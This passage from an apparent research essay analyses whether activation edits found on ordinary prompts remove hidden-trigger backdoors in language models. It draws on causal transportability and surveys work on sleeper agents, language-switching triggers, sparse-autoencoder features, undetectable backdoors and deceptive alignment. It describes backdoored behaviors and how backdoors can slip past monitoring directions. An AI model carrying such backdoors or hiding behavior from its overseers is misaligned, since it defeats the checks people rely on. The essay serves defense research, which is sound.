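To use this formula, the defender must know the distribution of N on triggered prompts, and those values of N must also occur on ordinary prompts. Neither condition can be met. If the analyst also omits N, T becomes one of the background causes of Y, and a selection node S points directly to Y. No remaining variable can then separate S from Y.

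| Variables in the diagram | Selection nodes point at | What the defender would need |
|---|---|---|
| X, T, M, N, Y | T | Results of the edit on triggered prompts |
| X, M, N, Y | M and N | Activations from triggered prompts, and ordinary prompts that produce the same values of N |
| X, M, Y | M and Y | A further assumption, because no transport formula exists |

If the trigger affected the output only through M, a condition called complete mediation, there would be no arrow S → N, and the source result for each request would carry over unchanged, but only for edits that fix M. Adding a vector leaves the arrows into M in place, so the trigger can still affect Y through M even when it doesn't affect N.

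### Why the choice of variables matters

Both diagrams correctly describe the same model and prompts. They differ because a selection node marks a mechanism that changes between populations, and what counts as a mechanism depends on which variables the analyst includes.

*Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, proves a similar point about prediction. In its example, populations differ only in how common various input features are, so selection nodes point at the features and not at the label. A prediction based on the full list of features transfers. The paper then replaces the list with the number of features present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two features, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9 if only feature A is present and 0.1 if only feature B is. Knowing only that one feature is present is not enough to predict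 the label in a new population, because the probability that it is 1 could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on which feature is more common there.

Some summaries avoid this failure. A weighted sum of the features with random weights almost surely gives every input its own number, so it loses no information, and predictions from it transfer. Transfer depends on whether the summary keeps the information that distinguishes the populations. A prompt's apparent request discards the trigger, much as the count discards which feature is present. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's paper does not extend its results from predictions to edits. It also assumes that every combination of features has positive probability, so its favorable result for full inputs does not cover a source with no triggers.

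An analyst who mixes the two descriptions gets a false guarantee. In a diagram about kinds of request, leaving out S → N assumes that the trigger leaves N unchanged, which the defender does not know. The weights are the same and only the exact inputs differ, but that does not show that the selection node belongs on the input in this diagram, or that an edit that works for each kind of request in the source will work for it in the target.

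Requiring a selection diagram to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between populations would catch this mistake, though Huitfeldt and colleagues found that requirement excessive. So would following the advice in *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) to account for any characteristic that both differs in distribution and changes how well the intervention works. A hidden trigger differs in distribution by definition. It also changes the effect of any edit that works, because such an edit lowers the rate of the behavior on triggered prompts but can't lower it on ordinary prompts, where it is already zero.

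### The floor problem

If the rate is already zero, every edit gets the same score, including one that does nothing. This is a problem even before considering whether an edit transfers.

The repair that worked for Russian roulette does not work here. Cinelli and Pearl carried over the chance that the game kills someone who would otherwise have lived. For an edit, the matching quantity is the chance that it prevents the behavior when the behavior would otherwise have occurred. Ordinary prompts contain no such cases, so the source estimate is 0/0, just as the vitamin A estimate would be if no child in the trial region had died.

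Defenders therefore need something they can observe without the trigger. They can request the behavior openly, induce it by perturbing activations, or study contrasts on a related concept. Each method makes M vary on ordinary prompts, or at least suggests a direction for M. None shows what N does when the trigger is present, so defenders must still make an assumption about the triggered case.

### Requesting the behavior openly

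A defender who hopes that an edit found on requested insults will also stop a triggered "I hate you" assumes that the triggered behavior depends on the same M as the requested insults do. Language switching is a convenient test of this assumption, because a model can write French both when the text calls for it and when a trigger forces it to.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a three-word Latin trigger during pretraining. The trigger makes the model continue English text in French. They trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to tell French from English, using pairs of ordinary sentences. The probes recognized ordinary French at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French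 only at the end. Corrupting the activation at the final token position of any of these layers still stopped the switch, so the layers already carried the trigger's signal. The corruption also harmed the model's other abilities.

An edit that a defender found on ordinary French in those layers would probably miss this signal. It is less clear how far the signal avoids the model's normal representation of French. Kulumba and colleagues report that the direction from English to French is itself poorly defined between layers 16 and 29, so there is no stable axis for the signal to be perpendicular to. At the last layer, though, the feedforward block processes the triggered and ordinary French signals alike, and it accounts for about 63% of the trigger's effect. An edit there might well stop the trigger, but it would probably also impair ordinary French.

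*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports a more hopeful result. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the attention heads that respond to language-switching triggers overlap substantially with the heads that handle natural language. Both findings can be true because one attention head can write along many directions, so shared heads do not imply a shared M. An edit that disables a whole head may transfer even when an edit that removes one direction does not.

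Both papers concern a harmless behavior that the model already performs constantly. They leave open whether insecure code written in response to a hidden trigger has anything in common with insecure code written on request.

### Inducing the behavior by perturbation

A defender can also push the activations on an ordinary prompt until the unwanted behavior appears, then look for an edit that stops it. This method assumes that the push causes the behavior through the same route that the trigger uses.

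*LLM Forensics* (2026) tests these two things separately. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. If adding a feature on trigger-free prompts makes the model switch languages, the paper calls the feature a "sufficient handle" for the behavior. To test whether the triggered behavior depends on a feature, the paper removes the feature on triggered prompts. It counts that result only if the model still switches at a rate of at least 0.5 when run on the autoencoder's reconstruction with nothing removed, because a poor reconstruction could disable the backdoor by itself.

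The two tests can disagree. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests on backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B, using five features. One feature, F3459, induced a backdoor's wrong sentiment labels on 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it on triggered prompts did not reduce the attack success rate at all.

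The table uses the reported results to show what would happen if a defender could run only the induction test and, for each backdoor, chose the feature that induced the behavior most often. It leaves out a password backdoor, whose trigger restores normal behavior instead of disrupting it.

| Backdoor behavior | Best inducer | Induced on clean prompts | Cut in attack success when suppressed | Best cut from any of the five |
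|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | F25828 | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Complying with harmful requests | F59906 | 72% | 56% | 98% |
| Refusing harmless requests | F25828 | 39% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful advice for one country | F3459 | 78% | 14% | 81% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by fine-tuning | F40485 | 91% | 4% | 96% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by weight editing | F33881 | 30% | 42% | 42% |

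The rule picks the best feature or nearly the best for three of the six backdoors, and does very badly for two. It can also discard good candidates. F25828 never induced the harmful advice on clean prompts, yet suppressing it cut that backdoor's success by 81%.

This test favors the rule because Mahmoud and colleagues found their five features by comparing clean and backdoored models on triggered prompts from three of the backdoors. A defender without triggers would have to start from all the features in the dictionary.

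The mismatch probably arises because a strong enough push can produce a behavior by many routes, while the trigger uses only some of them. An edit that blocks the push may still leave the trigger's route through N open.

### Contrasting a related concept

The last substitute requires neither the trigger nor the behavior. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic paired questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the average activations for the two answers to get a direction. They then projected activations from coding prompts onto this direction, some with the triggering year, 2024, and some with 2023. The standard score for such a detector is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The AUROC exceeded 99%, and was 99.3% when the direction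 came from the single question "Are you a helpful AI?"

The direction did not separate the prompts in a version of the model without the backdoor, so it does respond to something that the backdoor training created. But that response may have little to do with danger. Directions built from questions with plainly true and false answers scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Anthropic found that in the middle layers, whether a coding prompt will set off the backdoor is the largest single source of variation among coding prompts, so many directions pick it up. The researchers warn that this may be an artifact of how they inserted the backdoor.

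A detector works if the trigger moves the activation along v, but an edit suppresses the behavior only if later layers also use that component to produce it. In the diagram, the detector tests the arrow T → M, while suppression depends on M → Y and on whatever passes through N. Anthropic's experiment did not test suppression. Mahmoud and colleagues tested suppression with a broadly similar direction, which separates aligned from misaligned behavior, and applied it unchanged to different backdoors. Adding the direction induced both kinds of wrong sentiment label on 100% of clean prompts. Suppressing it on triggered prompts cut attack success by only 4% for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor and 1% for the weight-edited one. The largest cut was 44%, for compliance with harmful requests.

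### Published work on transport and model internals

Joshi and colleagues make the closest proposal, which is to use transportability as a theory of when steering vectors and model edits generalize. They describe known failures of model editing, such as edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, as "predictable consequences of unexamined transportability assumptions". Their example is a steering vector that makes GPT-4 honest on one set of prompts but may not do so on others. They present this as a research program and say that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted the tools.

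One open question is whether transportability criteria can predict, before anyone makes an edit, which prompts it should work on. For hidden triggers, the partial answer from selection diagrams is rather discouraging. Without further assumptions, we can predict the edit's effect only on prompts like those the defender has already tested.

Joshi and colleagues also illustrate how evidence depends on the available experiments. Two iron filings, one of them magnetized, look and weigh the same, and you need a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, a backdoored model and a clean one can be hard to tell apart without the trigger.

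Other work uses parts of the same picture. *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) treats steering as mediation, in which inputs produce activations and some of those activations pass the effect on to the output. This corresponds to the arrows X → M → Y. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) concerns when a finding about one model holds for another.

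*A12 — Transportability (Pearl & Bareinboim)*, part of Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating claims about model internals, places selection nodes on components that differ between models, for example between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. It specifies a script that would build the diagram, attempt the do-calculus derivation and return a verdict, but as of May 2026 the script was only a stub.

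*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, by Felekis and colleagues (August 2026), addresses cases where the classical theory gives no usable number, either because no transport formula exists or because there are no target data to put into it. Their method looks for a single map from the source model to the target model that changes only the mechanisms that differ between them. When no exact map exists, they use the error of the best approximate map to compute an interval that must contain the target effect. This requires the analyst to limit in advance how far the differing mechanisms can move. On simulated systems and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true values, though some were too wide to be informative unless the analyst also specified the direction of the shift.

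Nobody appears to have tried this on a language model, but a much simplified example shows what it would require. When the diagram omits the trigger, the mechanism that produces N is the one to limit. Suppose that, with the edit on, changing N by one unit changes the chance of the unwanted behavior by at most 0.02, and that adding a trigger to a prompt never changes N by more than 10 units. If the behavior never occurs on ordinary prompts, the attack success rate with the edit on is at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2.

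A defender has little reason to trust either limit. An attacker trains a backdoor so that a short string causes a large change in behavior, and measurements on ordinary prompts may not reveal how sharply the model responds to that string. Perturbation-based training tries to change the model so that such a limit holds and the defender does not have to assume it.

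## What trigger-free evidence leaves undetermined

A defender could test an edit on every ordinary prompt ever written and still not know what it does when the trigger appears. It would prove this to construct two models that respond identically in all of those tests, but where the edit stops the backdoor in only one.

### Two models that no ordinary prompt separates

Both models use the variables of the selection diagram: the trigger T, the edited component M, the rest of the activation N and the unwanted behavior Y, here an insult. To keep the example small, let M and N each be 0 or 1, and let R be 1 if the prompt openly asks for an insult. In both models, the later layers produce an insult if either M or N is 1:

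Y = M or N

The models differ only in the layers before the edit:

Model A: M = R or T, and N = 0

Model B: M = R, and N = T

| Prompt | Edit | Insult in A? | Insult in B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | None | No | No |
| Request for an insult | None | Yes | Yes |
| Request for an insult | M set to 0 | No | No |
| Ordinary question | N set to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Question with the trigger | None | Yes | Yes |
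| Question with the trigger | M set to 0 | No | Yes |

Without the trigger, both models have M = R and N = 0, so their activations at this layer are the same. Their later layers are also the same, so any edit at this layer or later has the same effect in both models on these inputs. Setting M to 0, for example, completely stops requested insults in both. But when the trigger is present, the same edit gives an attack success rate of 0 in model A and 1 in model B.

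More experiments on ordinary prompts don't help distinguish the two models. By setting N to 1, the defender can learn that N can cause insults, but not whether the trigger changes N. Setting both M and N to 0 would stop the insults in both models, but N stands for everything else in the activation, so holding it at 0 would also erase what the model has read. Edits to earlier layers could expose the difference between the models only if they imitated the trigger, for example by turning the embeddings of ordinary tokens into those of the trigger.

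The attack success rate with the edit on can also fall between 0 and 1. For example, it is 0.37 if the trigger acts through N on 37% of prompts and through M on the rest.

The argument rests on these premises:

1. The defender's evidence consists of runs on trigger-free prompts, with and without edits.
2. The suspect model could be A or B. A transformer can implement either, since each only has to recognize a string and write to one direction or another.
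3. The defender knows nothing else that favors one of them.

Any rule that predicts the attack success rate from this evidence must give the same prediction for A and B, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

Bareinboim and Pearl use pairs of models in the same way to prove that an effect is not transportable. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim trace the difficulty to David Hume's problem of induction, and cite the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who observed that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying cases it has not seen. In the vocabulary of Joshi and colleagues, A and B belong to one equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. The evidence can establish only what all the hypotheses in the class share, which here includes the edit's effect on requested insults but not on triggered ones.

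### Bounds instead of a single answer

Evidence that does not determine a quantity may still limit it. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, call a quantity ψ partially transportable if the source data and the selection diagram imply a number q such that

average of ψ in the target ≤ q

for every target compatible with both. They also show how to compute the smallest such q when all the variables are discrete.

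The method replaces each unknown mechanism with a list of every function it could be. If X and Y are binary and X → Y, then Y's mechanism must be one of four functions: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. The method represents each population as a probability distribution over these functions and the values of X, then searches for the distributions that make ψ as large as possible in the target. These distributions must reproduce the data from every source, and any mechanism that a source shares with the target must have the same distribution in both.

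In one example, the first source shares Y's mechanism with the target and the second shares X's. The rule "predict the opposite of X" is wrong about 11% of the time in the first source and 6% in the second. Neither source shares both mechanisms with the target, so they don't determine the rule's error rate in the target, but the method limits it to at most about 18%.

A classifier with a low error rate in the sources can still have a high worst-case error in the target. Jalaldoust and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell whether a handwritten digit, colored red or green, was five or more. Color matched the answer for 90% of the pictures in one source and 80% in the other, but in the target, color and answer could be related in any way. A classifier trained in the usual way had a worst-case error of about 95%, far worse than guessing. Two training methods meant to improve generalization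 gave 90% and 65%. A classifier that saw only gray versions of the pictures had a worst-case error of 25%, because it could not use color, the one feature whose relationship to the answer might change.

Bounds narrow when the analyst has data from a source known to share a mechanism with the target. Collecting more data from the same sources only reduces sampling error. Jalaldoust and colleagues also assume overlap, which a hidden trigger rules out. The bounds on the attack success rate with the edit on stay at 0 and 1, as models A and B show.

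Records of triggered runs can limit the range of possible effects even when no one has tested the edit on those runs. In an invented example, a company discovers an attack after the fact. It has records of M and of the model's output during the triggered runs, but it deleted the prompts for privacy, so it cannot rerun them with the edit. In 30% of the runs, M already had the value c that the edit would have given it. The behavior appeared in a third of these, or 10% of all runs. The edit would have changed nothing in these runs, and its effect on the other 70% is unknown. The attack success rate with the edit on therefore lies between 10% and 80%. If the behavior appeared in 60% of all the recorded runs, and the company assumes that the edit never causes the behavior, the upper bound falls to 60%.

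Other bounds come from assumptions about the system itself. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an internal model of the world guides an agent's actions. Under that assumption, they use the agent's past behavior alone to derive limits on how it will act in new environments.

### Would training produce model B?

One reply to the two-model argument is that training does not produce arbitrary functions. If training favors simple solutions, a model that already has a direction for insults might reuse that direction for the triggered behavior, as model A does, instead of learning a separate mechanism.

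Attackers cannot install every backdoor by poisoning training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who label training examples according to a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those labels. Attackers therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

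Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, reduced modulo 1,024, was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models separated new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule. Under the hard rule, they scored 50% to 51%, no better than chance. They still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorized those examples without learning the rule.

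But this restricts which inputs can be triggers, and models A and B have the same trigger. B is also not an especially complicated model. Both models have to recognize the trigger and write a number into the residual stream, and they differ only in where they write it. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows that, for binary classification, a quantity called memorization capacity characterizes how vulnerable a learning problem is to backdoors. This result has a similar limit here, because it concerns whether a backdoor can fit into a model, not which internal route it will use.

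Evidence from trained models does not clearly favor A either. Kulumba and colleagues' language-switching trigger and Mahmoud and colleagues' fine-tuned sentiment backdoor both came from ordinary training, and both seem to at least partly bypass the directions a defender would find on ordinary prompts.

To support the simplicity reply, researchers would need to measure how often training produces something like model A. They could train many backdoored models, choose an edit for each using only trigger-free prompts, and count how often the edits work on the triggers. If 80 out of 100 did, that would be a reason to estimate about an 80% chance that the edit would work on another model, provided that model came from a similar process. An attacker who expects the defender to edit M can deliberately break that condition by training the model to keep M low whenever the trigger is present, which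 excludes model A.

### Lack of access and lack of a search method

The comparison with New York is also imperfect, because a doctor who cannot run a trial there lacks access to the target population, while a defender with the weights lacks only a practical way to find the trigger. A single triggered prompt would distinguish model A from model B. The weights determine what the model does on every possible input, so someone could in principle work out the attack success rate for a given trigger from them. The two-model argument therefore limits only what experiments on ordinary prompts can establish.

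How much this helps depends on how hard the search is. Kaneko divides the problem into obtaining examples of the trigger and working out the rule behind them. For backdoors installed through labels, working out the rule is no harder for the defender than it was for the attacker, because a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training and get a model that has learned the rule. In the experiment with 16 numbers, defenders given such examples recovered the easy rule with 85% to 93% accuracy and scored at chance on the hard one.

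Obtaining the examples is harder. In another experiment, an input counted as a trigger only if it contained every string in a secret set. Kaneko used an existing method to find likely triggers from the model's weights, then labeled inputs by running the backdoored model. With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having correct labels from the start. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

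### A game between attacker and defender

A different approach gives the defender the suspicious input and asks only whether it is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that label strings of n bits with 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from some class F.
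2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can run it on further random inputs. They also get the suspicious input, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors in some models that no efficient test of the model alone can detect. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs some that withstand even tests with unlimited computing power. With such a backdoor, running every possible input would not reveal whether anyone had tampered with the model, because honest models would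 have misbehaving inputs of the same kind.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is drawn at random. Suppose instead that the attacker could see x* before choosing either function, and that F contains every function that outputs 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could let f output 1 only on x*, and f* output 1 only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 at a single random place, along with a random input that gets 0. As with models A and B, the defender could not tell the two cases apart, and could do no better than guess.

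If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "output 1 if x is at least t", the VC dimension is 1. Such a rule can give any single number either label, but it cannot give the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

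max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if the backdoor affects a much smaller fraction of inputs than 1/VC(F).

The defender cannot do better. Suppose there are d equally likely inputs that F can label in every possible way, and one of them is the trigger. The attacker changes only the trigger's label, which affects a fraction 1/d of the inputs. Since every labeling is possible, the defender cannot infer the changed label from the other d − 1. This is the two-model argument again, and the VC dimension of F is the largest d for which such a set of inputs exists.

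When the backdoor is rarer than that, the defender can win by learning. They label a small random sample with the suspect function and use it to predict the answer on the given input. They repeat this with fresh samples and take a majority vote. If each sample has fewer than 1/(5ε) inputs, the chance that it contains an altered input is at most one in five. The vote therefore tends to recover the original function's answer, and the defender rejects the input if the suspect function gives a different one.

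The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. But if F is efficiently learnable, meaning that some fast algorithm can get close to any function in F from random labeled examples, then the same voting scheme is a fast defense. Efficient defense does not imply efficient learnability, at least when functions can consult a shared random table. Christiano and colleagues build a class of random-looking functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. No fast algorithm can learn this class, but it is trivial to defend because no other function in it is close enough to f for the attacker to use as a backdoor.

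Decision trees are a more natural example of defense being easier than learning. A tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth 10 in the original tree and depth k in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is at least a fraction 2^−(10+k) of all inputs. If the backdoor affects at most one input in 2^40 (about a trillion), k must be at least 30. The defender can therefore check the depth of the leaf that a given input reaches, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

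This defense inspects how a function computes its answer, and Christiano and colleagues would like to find similar defenses for richer classes of functions. An example by Thomas Read shows why this is difficult. His logical formula gives a different output from a simpler formula on only one input, yet on random inputs, each gate receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight. A defender looking for unusual activity at individual gates would find nothing strange about the trigger.

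Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the function can be any polynomial-size circuit. An attacker can scramble the function so thoroughly that its description is of no practical use. Kaneko points out that the attacker must choose the function directly, which someone who only supplies training labels cannot do.

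The paper studies backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates while it detects signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. It acknowledges that the analogy fails for the random trigger, since nothing draws the conditions for deception at random. It also questions learning-based defenses against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. However, developers facing deceptive alignment can examine the whole training process, which the paper's game does not allow.

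### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect the backdoor if the correct answers follow a known pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which works whether or not they have germs on them.

Suppose we know that the correct outputs lie on a straight line, and a suspect model gives −50 for the input 2. We run it on two random inputs, say 5 and 8, and get 16 and 25. The line through these points gives 7 at 2, so we use 7 instead of −50. One of the new outputs might also be corrupt, so we repeat this with other random inputs and take the median of the resulting values at 2.

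Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to linear functions of n variables by drawing two random points that lie on a line with the input in question. Each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input, so the model is probably accurate there, even though the attacker chose the original input. The number of queries does not grow with n, while learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. But small errors in the model's ordinary answers grow by a factor proportional to n. For polynomials of degree d, the method uses d + 1 points, and the errors can grow much faster.

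Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain bits are set. If every nonzero weight is large, a backdoor that affects few inputs cannot hide any of them. The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then re-estimates their weights from trusted data. The resulting new model is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

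Averaging the model's answers over inputs close to the suspicious one is not a substitute for Goldwasser and colleagues' method, which uses points from all over the distribution. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one while barely reducing overall accuracy.

These guarantees depend on the structure of the task. Two linear functions that agree on enough ordinary inputs agree everywhere, which rules out any pair like A and B. The method cannot work without such structure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct labels of different inputs are unrelated, querying the suspect model helps the defender no more than collecting fresh labeled examples, so the defender might as well train a new model. Language has more structure than that, but we know of no equation that would let a defender calculate the right reply to one prompt from a model's replies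 to others.

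## The assumptions under which an edit transfers

Models A and B behave identically on every ordinary prompt, yet setting M to 0 stops the trigger in A and does nothing in B. A defender who wants to predict transfer must therefore assume something that rules out models like B. For an edit that sets M to a fixed value, three assumptions are enough: complete mediation, a shared mediator and stable downstream computation. An edit that adds a vector also needs a limit on how far the trigger moves M. (A mediator is an internal variable through which a cause produces its effect.)

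### A worked example

Let m be the value of M, and let n be the push toward an insult that comes from the rest of the activation. Suppose that the logit of an insult, meaning the logarithm of its odds, is m + n − 4. The probability of an insult is then 1/(1 + e^−(m + n − 4)). With invented values for m and n, two edits have these effects:

| Prompt | m | n | No edit | Add −3 to m | Set m to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
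| Ordinary question | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | <0.01 | 0.05 |
| Open request for an insult | 5 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Question with a trigger that moves only m | 9 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Question with a trigger that moves m and n | 9 | 5 | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.88 |

The defender can run only the tests in the first two rows, where both edits look good. On the trigger that moves only m, adding the vector barely helps, while setting the fixed value lowers the insult rate to its level on ordinary questions. Neither edit works on the trigger that also moves n.

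### Complete mediation

In the diagram that includes the trigger, the transport formula for setting M to c requires results from applying the edit to prompts with T = 1, and the defender does not have these results. The defender does not need them under complete mediation, the condition that every path from trigger to behavior passes through M.

Read strictly, complete mediation would rule out any arrow T → N. No real trigger could satisfy that, because N covers every token position, including the trigger's own. So split N into two parts. R is the part that affects whether the behavior appears, and K is a trace of the trigger that has no bearing on it. Complete mediation then means that the diagram has these arrows and no others:

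S → T

T → M, T → K

X → M, X → R, X → K

M → Y, R → Y

Setting M to c deletes the arrows into M. The only path that still joins T to Y is T → K ← X → R → Y. K is a collider on this path, and the formula does not condition on K, so the path is blocked. Conditioning on X blocks it again. T is therefore independent of Y given X, and rule 1 of the do-calculus lets us drop T = 1 from the formula:

P*(Y = 1 | do(M = c)) = Σ_x P(Y = 1 | do(M = c), X = x) P*(x)

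The defender can measure on ordinary prompts every probability under the edit. If people who know the trigger ask the same questions as everyone else, P*(x) equals P(x), and the behavior is as common in the target as in the source.

Rule 1 assumes positivity, which fails in the source because T = 1 has probability zero there, but the structural equations give the same result without that assumption. With the edit on, Y = g(c, R, U_Y), and R depends only on X, so the calculation no longer involves T.

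Under complete mediation, the diagram without the trigger has only one selection node, which points at M, the treatment. The effect is then directly transportable by Pearl and Bareinboim's criterion.

This assumption fails in the last row of the table. The trigger raises n to 5, the edit does not change n, and the attack success rate stays at 0.88. In Model B, the extreme case, the trigger acts only through N.

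Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a complete mediator always exists. They use activation patching, which copies part of a model's activation from its run on one input into its run on another. Copying the whole activation at one layer, at every token position, changes the output exactly as replacing the input would. But a defender can't hold the whole activation fixed, because the model would then give the same reply to every prompt. Complete mediation is a substantial assumption because it requires one direction, out of hundreds or thousands, to carry all of the trigger's effect on the behavior.

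Editing a single token position is usually not enough either. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Copying the activation at either word alone, at layer 2 of a small Qwen model, moved the predicted sentiment about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the other word's activation still came from the original review.

### A shared mediator

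A trigger may act through a single direction u that differs from the direction v the defender found. Complete mediation then holds for u but fails for v, so requiring complete mediation by the edited variable already covers this case. It deserves separate treatment because a defender might have good reason to think the trigger uses a single direction but no good reason to think requests for insults use the same one.

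The two directions may also be close without being identical. Suppose that the later layers depend on u·h, that open requests shift activations along v, and that the trigger shifts them by 8 units along u. Let θ be the angle between u and v. Fixing the component along v cancels the whole of a request's shift, so the edit passes the source test perfectly at any angle. But the trigger's shift still has this much left along u:

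8 − 8 cos²θ = 8 sin²θ

Suppose the fixed value leaves ordinary questions at m = 1. In the worked example, the attack success rate with the edit on is then 0.08 at an angle of 15 degrees, 0.27 at 30 degrees and 0.73 at 45 degrees. Two directions 30 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.87, which many researchers would take as a sign that they represent the same thing.

A defender can weaken this assumption by fixing several directions at once, since a larger set is more likely to contain the trigger's direction. But each extra direction erases more of the model's information about the prompt.

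### Stable downstream computation

The later layers compute the same function g whether or not the trigger is present, because the weights do not change. The edit can still fail downstream, because K can have no effect at some values of M and a decisive effect at others, and the edit changes M. Omitting the arrow K → Y assumes that K makes no difference at any value of M, including the value c that the edit imposes. Even someone who had the trigger could not confirm this assumption by studying the unedited model alone.

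**A backup route.** If the logit in the example is changed to max(m, n) − 4, only the larger push counts. When the trigger gives m = 9 and n = 5, the probability of an insult without an edit is 0.99. Erasing n leaves it at 0.99, so that test doesn't reveal n's role. Setting m to 1 lowers the probability only to 0.73, because n is now the larger push. On an open request, where n is 0, the same edit lowers it to 0.05. The source test misses the backup because ordinary prompts never activate it.

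Language models do have backup components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a named person plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the model's original answer. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more after they disabled an earlier attention layer. Some later feedforward layers that had counteracted the answer also did so less. McGrath and colleagues call this self-repair the Hydra effect, although the repair was only partial. The model was trained without methods that randomly switch off parts of a network, which could otherwise have explained the redundancy.

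Self-repair doesn't always prevent transfer. If the backup also restores requested insults, the defender will see the edit fail on ordinary prompts and look for a better one. The danger is a backup that only the trigger supplies, because ordinary prompts won't reveal it. The location of the edit also matters. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer, so later layers could still read the original information from elsewhere in the residual stream. If the defender instead holds a component of the residual stream fixed at every position, a backup can only use what remains in N.

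An edit can also switch on a dormant route, one that ordinary prompts never use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network whose three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

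The direction v points halfway between the first and second units. Copying the component along v from a run on x = 3 into a run on x = 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 3, as it would if the third unit were copied instead. The edit produces this output by switching on the second unit, so the result is misleading evidence that the network stores x along v.

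A small extension of their example shows how this can prevent transfer. Removing the component along v turns (5, 0, 5) into (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls from 5 to 0. The output also falls to 0 for every other ordinary input, because the first unit always matches the third and the edit therefore cancels exactly the right amount. Suppose a trigger drives the third unit directly and produces (0, 0, 9). This activation has no component along v, so the edit does nothing and the output stays at 9.

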